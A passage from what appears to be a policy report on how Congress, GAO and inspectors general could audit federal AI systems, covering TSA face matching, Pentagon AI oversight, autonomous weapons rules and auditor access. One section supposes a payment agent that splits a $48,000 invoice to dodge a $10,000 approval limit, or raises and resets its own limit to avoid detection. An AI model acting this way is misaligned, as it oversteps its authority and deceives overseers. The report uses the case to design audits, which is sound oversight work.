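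For PCLOB's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by TSA* (2025), the staff reviewed program documents and existing evaluations and worked with DHS offices. They concluded that the technology can match faces to documents better than human screeners can, The Washington Times (2025) reported. This is an important point in TSA's favor because the realistic alternative is to rely on officers, who get tired and also make mistakes. The staff also urged DHS to set accuracy standards for its vendors so that error rates would not differ among demographic groups (Whitford and Hughes, *US PCLOB staff urge accuracy standards for TSA facial recognition vendors*, 2025). Auditors could then compare measured error rates with a set threshold.

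The staff also found that DHS's chief privacy officer had not done a review of TSA's program that the 2023 directive required, and that TSA had not disclosed a schedule for such reviews, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). The staff could not tell whether the directive was still in force. DHS had removed it from its website shortly after February 14, 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. If the directive has lapsed, the department's own requirement to test these systems for bias has lapsed with it.

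DHS published its test results four months before ICE put Mobile Fortify into operation. The airport figures are a poor guide to the app's accuracy because an officer may hold the phone at an angle, outdoors, in front of someone who does not want to cooperate. The app also searches millions of images instead of comparing a face with one, and the 99 percent success rate at airport checkpoints does not measure the risk of a false match in such a search.

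A useful field test would have officers scan volunteers whose identities the testers know, using the same phones, software version and match threshold that officers use on duty. Some scans would take place at dusk, in the rain and through car windows. Some volunteers should have no photo in the database, because any name the app returns for them is wrong. The testers would need to recruit enough people of each race, sex and age group to distinguish real differences in error rates from chance.

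## Could these tools notice an AI system acting beyond its authority?

Congress's tools could reveal that an AI system had exceeded its authority, but probably only months later, and only if the agency had recorded what the system did. The Pentagon is the most important case because it plans to connect AI agents to its command systems and has far fewer independent weapons testers than in early 2025.

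### How an agent differs from a scoring model

A scoring model, such as one the IRS uses to rate tax returns, produces an output that an auditor can later compare with the actual outcome. An AI agent takes a series of actions through other systems. It might read an invoice, look up the contract, fill in a payment form and submit it, choosing each step based on the one before.

An AI agent can do something it had no authority to do and still produce a correct document, so checking a sample of its outputs against the right answers is a poor test of whether it stayed within its authority. An auditor has to compare the agent's whole sequence of actions with its permissions.

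### A payment agent that exceeds its limit

Suppose an agency lets an AI agent pay suppliers' invoices of up to $10,000 and requires an employee to approve anything larger. The agent receives an invoice for $48,000. Approvals are slow, so it splits the bill into five payments of $9,600 and sends them the same afternoon. Each payment is under the limit, and the supplier receives the right amount for goods that arrived, but the agent has spent $48,000 without the required approval.

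An auditor who examined payments one at a time would probably miss this. If the agent made 40,000 payments in a year and split each of 20 invoices into five payments, 100 of the 40,000 would be parts of split invoices. A random sample of 100 payments would have a 22 percent chance of including any of them, and each would look normal on its own. A search of all the payments for invoices on which the agent had paid more than $10,000 in total would find all 20. It would also find any installments that an employee had approved, so the auditor would need other records to distinguish those from the unapproved splits.

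| Record | What it should contain | What it would reveal here |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Every instruction, step and payment, with the time | The agent turned one invoice into five payments |
| Agent identity | A separate account for the agent | The agent sent the payments, not an employee |
| Permission history | The agent's limits, each change to them and who made it | The limit that afternoon was $10,000 |
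| Human approvals | Who approved what, when, and what they saw | Nobody approved the $48,000 |

The identity record is easy to get wrong. If the agent works through an employee's account, the payment system will show that the employee made five payments, and an investigator may blame the employee for what the agent did.

The permission history matters most if the agent also has administrator rights. The agent could then raise its own limit to $50,000, pay the whole invoice at once and set the limit back to $10,000. An auditor who checked only the current settings would find nothing wrong. The agency therefore needs to keep the permission history somewhere the agent cannot edit.

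The agency could catch the split payments the same day if its payment system totaled them by invoice. None of Congress's tools works that fast. An inspector general has a legal right to all four records and could run the search, but would first need a reason to examine this agent, which a tip from an employee might provide. Otherwise the discovery would have to wait for a planned review, and VA's inspectors took eight months from opening their review of chat tools to issuing a final report.

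GAO could run the same search at several agencies, but its audit of AI at the IRS took almost two years. GAO may also have trouble getting the permission records, as it did when it tried to determine what level of access the DOGE teams had.

If Congress wrote to an agency asking whether any AI agent had exceeded its limits, the agency could truthfully answer "none that we know of" without ever having looked. Members would learn more by asking how many agents can make payments, what their limits are and when someone last searched for invoices split to stay under those limits. At a hearing, an official might admit under oath that nobody had ever searched. Neither a letter nor a hearing would reveal such payments unless someone had already found them.

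By then, part of the evidence may be gone. The agency would keep its financial records, but it might decide that the National Archives' guidance lets it discard the agent's record of its intermediate steps. Without that record, an investigator could see the five payments but might not be able to establish why the agent split the bill.

Some compliance findings are more useful for agents than for other AI. An official deciding whether to grant an authorization to operate should consider what the system can access. Most of USDA's AI lacked this authorization, and an agent without it may have access to systems that nobody meant to give it.

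### Agents at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes Agent Network, a project to embed AI agents in command-and-control systems such as the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform. Another project, Enterprise Agents, is for office work. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, described both projects in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) but did not say what the agents would be allowed to do without a person's approval. Agents are among the ten AI uses that GAO examined for its October 2026 review of the Pentagon.

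The department is also reorganizing around autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that the department had set deadlines for establishing it.

Congress cannot look up these systems in a public inventory, because the Defense Department does not have to list individual uses. Officials told GAO that the department had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and that the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). An inventory like the civilian one would help only a little with agents, because overseers also need to know which other systems a tool can change.

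### The office that oversees responsible AI

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the Pentagon's work to make AI safe and trustworthy, which the Pentagon calls "Responsible AI." The military services and defense agencies carry out much of this work. In its October review, GAO found that the CDAO was understaffed. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring.

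The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's findings. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning what others were doing while it built its own AI governance system. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

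GAO also surveyed ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI use each. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four said their offices had not identified its operational risks. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind contractors' proprietary models. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where some of the riskiest uses are likely to be.

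The answers about monitoring are the most worrying, since an office that doesn't monitor an agent is unlikely to notice when the agent exceeds its permissions. But GAO chose only ten uses and cannot generalize from them to the whole department. The survey also ended in August 2025, 14 months before publication, so some offices may have started monitoring since. And officials' answers can't establish whether an agent stayed within its limits, because they only record what the officials believe.

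The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to write a charter for the council and to address the staff shortage. Neither would require anyone to keep an action log. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations about its AI workforce and cooperation on AI.

In August 2025, the department moved the CDAO down the hierarchy, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Mapes disagrees and says the move has made AI more prominent and freed his office to work faster. Both could be true, since the office could deliver AI faster but have less power to stop a military service from using it badly.

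The Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General evaluated the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), but it looked only at how the office developed strategy and policy, not at whether AI systems stayed within their authority. It said it would consider a later evaluation of how the CDAO buys and develops AI products.

### Fewer independent weapons testers

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Such tests can reveal whether an autonomous weapon attacks something outside its assigned area when an enemy jams its signals or tries to deceive it.

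In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 within weeks and had recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Only 106 of the original 126 posts were filled before the cuts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's staffing figures also show an uneven recovery. Posts for assessing cybersecurity fell from ten to five and then rose to nine, while those for land warfare fell from 19 to four and rose only to five. The office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

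Staff told GAO that they now had more programs to oversee, some in areas where they lacked expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped work on the contract with the organization that managed the data. The number of programs on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. The cuts do not explain the whole decline, because some programs had ended or finished testing.

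Oversight is particularly weak in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that lets the services develop weapons quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and its staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid required tests. GAO identified a higher risk of undetected faults, but it did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with such a fault. GAO's figures cover weapons of every kind, so they cannot be used to count the autonomous systems that have lost an independent tester.

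Congress has also been getting less information from the office. As of May 2026, DOT&E had not delivered an overdue report on how the cuts had affected its testing. In an August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of both chambers' armed services committees complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Those reports are one of the few places where a member without a security clearance for a program could learn that a weapon had failed a test. The members asked 26 questions, including what analysis had led to the removal.

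### What Congress learns about autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are not banned. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

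The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. This gives testers a definite standard for unsafe autonomy, which M-25-21 does not provide for civilian agents. The department must also retest a weapon after any change in how it operates, including changes caused by machine learning.

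Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an "urgent military need". Congress has added three reporting duties in recent defense authorization acts.

| Act | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024, section 251 | Changes to Directive 3000.09, with reasons | Within 30 days |
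| Fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | Waivers under the directive, with the reason, the system and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

The reports on waivers and deployments must be unclassified but may have classified annexes, according to the statutory text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* and a companion entry, both in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The defense committees should be able to learn from these reports which weapons the Pentagon has approved and when it skipped the senior review. Congress receives less information about civilian agencies' waivers, which go to OMB.

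But these duties cover decisions officials make before a weapon is used. They do not include promptly telling Congress when a weapon attacks outside its area, though NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate proposal to require incident reports.

The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and software that is not part of a weapon. An agent that recommends targets or moves orders between command systems could therefore fall outside it. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Congress had not passed laws on the department's use of AI models or the models' reliability when the research service wrote *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

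In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire and whether the unit developing autonomous weapons had anyone working on civilian harm. The law entitles Congress to an explanation of any changes, but only after the Pentagon has made them. Outsiders know little about how the existing rules work in practice, because the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

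Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon uses AI to draft mandatory reports to Congress, of which there were about 1,400 in 2020. If AI helps draft the yearly report on autonomous weapons, the committees should ask who checked the report against the approval files.

### Questions about AI in targeting

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also said the military had used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign.

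In a March 12 letter, more than 120 House Democrats, including Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and whether a human had verified the target. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days earlier, Air Force Times reported. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said publicly that the military used AI to process large amounts of data and that humans made the final decision on targets, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (2026). He was describing general practice, so his statement does not establish who or what selected the school, or how carefully anyone checked.

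Later evidence points to old data. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in July that the school had been on a list of verified targets. The military had allegedly relied on outdated information that the building was part of a base, although an analyst had reportedly questioned this as early as 2019. An article in Lawfare argues that the main problem was a deeply flawed target selection process, whether or not it involved AI.

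If an officer approved the school as a target because of bad information, the strike was an error, even if Maven had suggested the target. It would be unsafe autonomy only if a system had passed the target along without a required approval. An investigator could tell the two apart from the action log and the approval records, if the military kept them and linked them to the strike.

These tools may not always notice an AI system acting beyond its authority. A military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent into an earlier civilian death. If that is right, the military can't compare AI-assisted strikes with others or reliably find strikes in which a system exceeded its authority.

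Some members with the power to demand these records have shown little interest in them. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, could not say whether a person always approves strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he told NOTUS in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, adding that he was not looking for such detail. Congress needed no new legal power to learn more in this case, since a chairman can ask for a classified briefing and follow up with a subpoena.

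### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that delay also leads to deaths, because troops who wait years for a better weapon have to fight with a worse one while rival militaries invest heavily in AI. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said when he announced wider changes to how the department buys weapons. He justified the cuts at DOT&E by saying some of its work was redundant and slowed deployment, and he expected them to save more than $300 million a year.

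The military services have their own test teams in addition to DOT&E, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) pointed out. The department plans to use more digital engineering in its tests, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Ender's Foundry, a project in the department's AI strategy, is meant to speed up simulation. A simulator could run an agent through thousands of situations that might lead it to exceed its limits, far more than testers could stage on a range. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some of DOT&E's processes.

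These are good reasons to test faster, but the tester should still be independent. A service that wants a weapon has an incentive to judge its own tests generously, and Congress created DOT&E after serious testing failures, including with the M16 rifle. Simulations are also limited by what their designers thought to include, so they may miss a way for an agent to get around its limits.

Autonomy is most useful to the military where an enemy has cut communications, which also prevents anyone from supervising a weapon remotely. The only full log of the weapon's actions may be on the weapon itself, and if the weapon is a drone that destroys itself in the attack, the log is probably lost too. Testing before fielding is then the best chance to find out whether the weapon stays within its limits.

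### Why silence is weak evidence

The 2026 inspector general reviews at VA, USDA and the IRS did not report any AI system exceeding its permissions, but none of them was designed to look for one. The strike in Minab is not a confirmed case either, because no public evidence shows that a system acted without a required approval.

Congress might not learn that an agent had exceeded its authority. If the agent has no separate account, the agency might attribute the action to an employee. If the result was harmless, as with the split invoice, nobody would complain. M-25-21 requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI for adverse effects, but an agent can exceed its permissions without causing any. At the Pentagon, the incident might be classified.

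An agency's assurance that it knows of no such incident is therefore weak evidence unless the agency can describe how it searched for one. For the payment agent, a convincing answer would include the number of payments searched, the period they covered, and the number of invoices on which the agent paid more than its limit without approval.

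## What access and expertise would the tools need?

To measure how an agency's AI behaves, auditors need a way to query the system, records that link its outputs to what happened next, and people who know how to run tests. GAO and the inspectors general already employ some technical staff, but few have the job of testing other agencies' AI.

### Staff and budgets

GAO's science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). Its members hold 41 PhDs, and their fields include microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering. GAO also has an Innovation Lab of 15 people, who build data tools and help with reports on AI. The lab produced the 2021 framework, which includes running test cases through a model as a step for auditors, so it would be a natural place for GAO to start this testing.

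GAO as a whole is shrinking, from the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025 to an expected 3,210 in 2027, even if Congress raises its appropriation from $811.9 million to the $860 million it requested. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, GAO's acting head, Williams Brown (2026), told senators that the agency's budget had been flat since 2024 while pay and health insurance costs rose. Williams Brown also said that requests and legal mandates from Congress take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources, and that mandates have the highest priority. A committee that wants an AI system's error rate can therefore strongly influence whether GAO measures it.

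The inspectors general (IGs) have more people, spread over more than 70 offices. Those offices had about 13,800 employees and a combined budget of roughly $3.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Annual Report to the President and Congress* from CIGIE, the council of federal IGs. *Oversight diminished* (2026), from the Partnership for Public Service, found that the average cabinet department's IG office had 19 percent fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024.

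Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) in 2020 to oversee pandemic spending, and it is the closest thing IGs have to a shared technical unit. It runs on about $18.5 million a year, and its data scientists search more than a billion records for signs of fraud. They helped one IG build a model for reviewing about 2,400 pension plans, which led to more than $260 million in recoveries. PRAC also lent 27 data scientists to 14 IG offices, but that program ended in September 2025.

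Congress's other sources of technical advice do not audit agencies. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, has about 596 employees and asked for money to hire about five people with AI and data skills, according to an undated hearing summary by Citizen Portal. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, says it placed 15 fellows in January 2026 and has placed nearly 140 since 2015. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reported that 35 former fellows had become permanent staff by the end of 2025. These are too few people to test hundreds of systems, but one of them could have advised the senators who wrote to ICE about Mobile Fortify to ask for the match threshold.

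Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied technologies, including President Reagan's missile defense plans, and wrote around 50 reports a year at its height. It had about 150 staff and a budget of $22 million a year when lawmakers defunded it in 1995, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. That budget would be worth more than $45 million today. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reported that 34 House members asked for $6 million in May 2025 to restore the office. A new OTA could explain to a committee why face matching fails in poor light, but it would need a separate right of access to find out how often ICE's app fails.

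### Using AI and auditing AI

Most of the overseers' recent investment in AI is meant to help them do their existing work faster. GAO's August 2026 AI strategy is almost entirely about its own use of AI. In one passage, GAO calls for training in the latest methods for auditing agencies' AI, and teams from an internal group formed in 2023 collaborate on such audits. GAO rates its AI data and infrastructure as "foundational", the lowest of three levels, and the other four areas of the strategy as "developing", the middle level. It restored the post of chief technology officer in June 2026, mainly to plan its own technology.

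GAO (2026) listed ten ways it was using AI as of March 2026, such as sorting public comments and finding new laws that require a GAO audit. None of them tests another agency's model. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) similarly describes inspectors using AI to transcribe and summarize interviews and developing a chatbot to help staff find VA's rules. It has no plan for auditing AI, which is not surprising because OMB had asked for a strategy on using AI.

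Testing an AI system takes different skills from using one. An auditor who asks a chatbot to summarize an interview can check the summary against the transcript, but one who tests VA GPT has to decide what counts as an error in a medical note, draw a fair sample and find doctors to judge the sample.

GAO's experience with its own AI tools can still help it audit other agencies' AI. It plans to pilot its tools, set performance thresholds and consider shutting down tools that fall short, so its staff will have to learn how to measure a model's mistakes. AI could also do some of the reading in an audit. Caputo argues that it could let Congress and the courts query large sets of agency records cheaply and examine the substance of a decision. Auditors would have to check the AI's findings, but checking 50 suspicious payments is much less work than reading 40,000.

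Future audits will not necessarily test more models. HHS OIG says its planned *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* will examine the health department's framework for managing risk. Such an audit can produce useful compliance findings without measuring any model's error rate.

### Labels and logs

VA's inspectors explained that nobody can trace an AI-assisted medical note without a tag, but they did not recommend one. GAO's AI strategy sets a stricter rule for its own staff, who must disclose AI-generated content that informs an audit, review it, and base it on sources they can verify. A similar disclosure rule at VA would let auditors sample AI-assisted notes and check for such notes in the files of injured patients.

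VA has not published a cost for labeling AI-generated text in patient records. The cost should be low for Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts notes itself and could probably tag them automatically. Labeling is harder with the chat tools because clinicians copy text from a chat window into the record. They may forget the label or rewrite so much of the text that the label is misleading. VA could deal with some of these problems by saving the tools' outputs and searching a sample of notes for matching passages, which would also show how often clinicians leave the label off.

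An action log records what a system did as well as what it wrote. Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that would document the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system an agency uses in an administrative action. An auditor could use it to find out which version was running on a given day. The auditor would also need the log of an agent's payments to discover that it had split an invoice to avoid its spending limit.

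Storing the logs would cost little. If a payment agent produced 100 kilobytes of log for each of 40,000 payments a year, a year of logs would take up four gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. Privacy is a bigger problem, because a log of VA GPT would contain a second copy of veterans' medical details. An agency could encrypt the log, restrict access and delete entries after a fixed period unless an investigation is open. That period has to be longer than a typical audit, because with a one-year limit the IRS could have deleted much of the evidence before GAO finished its review.

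### Audit rights in contracts

According to GAO's review of AI purchases, M-25-22, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, directs agencies to include contract terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on one vendor. Agencies should decide early whether a system is likely to support a high-impact use and, if so, tell vendors what documentation they must provide. OMB encourages agencies to test products before and after purchase, but M-25-22 does not make this a general requirement. M-25-21 separately requires tests of high-impact AI.

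Without the right contract terms, an agency may be unable to require testing of an AI tool or share its outputs. To meet a deadline, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy an AI tool to help plan for natural disasters. This limited the terms it could add, so officials could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. On another FEMA project, officials could not share a damage-assessment model's outputs with state and federal partners because they had not obtained the necessary data rights.

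An audit clause in the contract would let the agency, its inspector general and GAO query the product, read the vendor's test reports and get notice of major updates. The clause should name GAO, which may otherwise have no right to subpoena the company's records.

Some vendors would charge more or decline to bid, and small companies might find the duties hardest to meet. But the government has some bargaining power. In August 2025 GSA reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OMB has told agencies to buy more through GSA. If GSA negotiated an audit clause in such an agreement, dozens of agencies would not have to negotiate their own. That clause would not cover specialized products bought elsewhere, such as the software behind Mobile Fortify.

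### Access to databases and test copies

Standing read access, which the DHS inspector general sought, would let auditors check what happened after an AI system produced an output. Creating a read-only account costs little compared with an audit, but each account adds some risk of a leak. The *Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act*, which the House passed in June 2026, offers a partial model. It would require the Treasury secretary to give a new inspector general access to information technology, data and records. The bill also refers to a written data-sharing agreement between them, so a reluctant secretary might still delay access by arguing over its terms.

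Past records cannot show how a system would handle a case that never came up. Each agency could let auditors test such cases on a copy of each high-impact system, kept separate from live records. With a copy of VA GPT and some realistic patient records, the VA inspectors could have run the clinical prompts they collected.

The cost of maintaining a copy would vary greatly. If each cost $100,000 a year, copies of all 445 high-impact uses would cost $44.5 million a year, more than twice PRAC's annual budget. Congress could start with the 20 systems that affect the most people, which would cost $2 million a year.

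A copy can also behave differently from the real system. Davis and colleagues describe a rule from aviation that engineers must test a whole system to find faults in it. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. One cause was inadequately reviewed updates to the control software, and another was pilots' lack of training in handling the resulting errors. A test copy of Mobile Fortify would therefore need the phone and a realistic database as well as the matching software, and officers would have to operate it.

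Vendors' updates also make it hard to know when auditors should repeat a test. Caputo suggests a "material-model-change trigger", under which a large enough update counts as a change to the rule the system applies and requires a new legal process. Agencies could use the same trigger for repeating tests. Otherwise auditors would have to repeat them after every minor update or trust that nothing important had changed.

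### Incident reports

Congress often learns about an error from a journalist or not at all. Extending the Senate proposal for Pentagon incident reports to civilian agencies would address this. Reporting would mainly take staff time. VA could add AI reports to its existing safety system, but other agencies might have to build one.

Staff can report only the mistakes they notice. Mandatory reporting could also make the agency that reports most honestly look the worst, and give managers a reason to define "incident" narrowly.

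Congress could reduce both problems by requiring agencies to report certain events automatically. Software can detect when a face-matching app returns two names for the same person in one encounter, an AI agent pays more than its limit on an invoice, or a reviewer reverses a decision, even if no employee suspects the AI. Some of these events would turn out to be harmless, so the agency should also report how many cases it checked and how many times people used the system.

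### A shared testing team

Few IG offices could keep a full team of AI testers busy, which is a good reason to share one. Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, expects that IGs may face more reviews of technical programs that need complex methods, and suggests in *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) that Congress may want to consider changing how IGs are organized and how they coordinate their work.

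The IGs' top legislative priority has been a permanent version of PRAC's data center, for which Congress provided $40 million in 2021 to create it and run it through fiscal year 2025, according to CIGIE. The permanent center would look for fraud and improper payments. Data scientists who do that work have some of the skills needed to test a model, but they would need a new assignment and help from people who know the subject.

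A team of 20 testers would cost about $5 million a year, before computing costs and fees for outside experts, if each tester cost $250,000 including overhead. That is about an eighth of one percent of what the government spends on IGs. The council of IGs (CIGIE) would find it hard to absorb the team without new money because it had 34 full-time positions, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*.

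Testers in a central office might know statistics but little about medicine or tax law. Following the model of PRAC's former program for lending staff, a tester could spend six months with VA's healthcare inspectors and then move to the IRS's auditors. The team should also not build the systems it tests. PRAC has developed an AI tool that identifies high-risk applications before an agency pays them, and someone else should audit that tool if agencies start to use it.

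### Two outside models

Federal auditors could learn from the access that AI companies have given outside evaluators. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has received non-public information from developers for some of its work. Developers may ask evaluators to leave some of this information out of published reports because it could help competitors.

An outside evaluator who is given confidential evidence can publish a conclusion, but readers cannot check all of the reasoning. An inspector general (IG) could do better by giving Congress the evidence that the public cannot see. The public report would give the conclusion and describe the kind of evidence left out, and the congressional committee would get the full version. An IG also has a legal right to an agency's records, whereas an outside evaluator usually depends on what a company agrees to share.

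The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses its own staff to test advanced models, so it can design its own test cases and rerun them on each new model.

The most useful lesson for IGs is to keep their own tests. VA's inspectors could collect a private set of recorded visits, have doctors agree on what a correct note for each visit should contain, and use the set to test each new version of VA GPT. Because the set would be private, the vendor could not tune the model to it. The set would be expensive to build, but inspectors could reuse it at little cost.

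The institute's results are less useful for judging what happens inside an agency. Its tests focus largely on dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, while a committee wants to know how often a tool fails in an ordinary clinic. The closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. GAO reports that the center intends to work with agencies on security evaluations and develop methods that others can use. IGs could apply those methods to their agencies' own cases.

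### Objections to deeper access

Agencies that handle secrets have good reason to worry about more people seeing their systems, but IGs already review some of the most sensitive ones. DoD OIG lists a classified joint evaluation, dated February 2026, of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency integrated Maven. Cleared auditors can work inside a secure facility and take out only their results. Copying every agency's logs into one database would be riskier, so a shared testing team should query the logs where they are stored.

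Vendors can reasonably object to handing over a model's code or internal numbers, which a competitor could use. Most tests for errors require neither, and a contract can bar the auditor from using the results commercially. If a test requires the model's internals, the auditor could examine them on the vendor's computers. Poor test results are not a trade secret, though a vendor may still dislike the publicity.

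Delay is a more serious drawback. VA leaders told GAO that a conventional contract can take two years to award, and that by then an agency is no longer buying anything innovative. If a tool helps veterans get benefits sooner, each extra month of testing harms veterans who are waiting. Agencies could limit the delay by starting with a small pilot and measuring errors while people use the tool. This would suit a tool that drafts letters for an employee to check, but it would be a bad way to test a system that can deny a benefit or identify a suspect, because the first error may do lasting harm.

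The Constitution limits who can run the tests and what they can do with the results. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of some expert agencies from removal by the president. Congress may struggle to give the leader of a new testing unit inside the executive branch that protection. GAO's head is safer from dismissal because GAO works for Congress, but the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give that official executive power. GAO can test a benefits model and publish its error rate, but ordering the agency to switch the model off would probably be unconstitutional. Congress could stop its use by passing a law or refusing to fund it.

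Finally, auditors may depend on the same experts who built or bought the system, and those experts are scarce. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed about AI purchases reported limited access to specialists such as data scientists, and VA officials said this had made it hard to set criteria for choosing a vendor. An audit could take these experts away from making the system safer, and they may share the agency's assumptions about which mistakes matter.

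Auditors need some help from the agency's experts, because nobody else knows how the system fits into the agency's work. Those experts could explain the system and check that the test is realistic, while the auditors choose the test cases and keep the answer key. For medical notes, VA's inspector general could pay doctors from outside the agency to decide what a correct note contains.

### Bills in Congress

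The main 2025 and 2026 bills that affect this capacity deal with fraud and funding. None of the measures below is designed to make auditors test an agency's AI.

| Measure | Effect on oversight | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One Big Beautiful Bill Act | Extends PRAC to September 2034 and gives it $88 million | Law since July 4, 2025 |
| Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act (H.R. 8312) | Creates a government-wide IG for fraud, which would absorb PRAC and have access to Treasury data | The House passed it on June 10, 2026; it lapses in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it |
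| Legislative branch funding for 2027 (H.R. 9010) | Stops GAO from suing over money the president refuses to spend, unless both chambers authorize the suit | The House Appropriations Committee approved it on May 20, 2026; neither chamber had passed it by July 30 |
| Revival of OTA | Restores an office to advise Congress on technology | Representative Mark Takano's office planned in late 2025 to reintroduce a bill but gave no date |

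H.R. 8312 would do the most to build a permanent technical unit, but it would put that unit in the Treasury Department. Many Democrats opposed the bill because they feared it would threaten privacy and increase political influence over IGs, according to Government Executive's *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (2026). Those concerns would apply even more strongly to a unit that tests AI, since an administration that promotes AI may not welcome a finding that its systems have a high error rate.

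The fight over GAO's funding could matter more. In 2025 House lawmakers tried and failed to cut its budget nearly in half, Roll Call reported. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 27 against an amendment to give GAO more money and 34 to 28 against another to remove the limit on its lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The limit covers suits over unspent money and would not stop GAO from suing for an agency's records.

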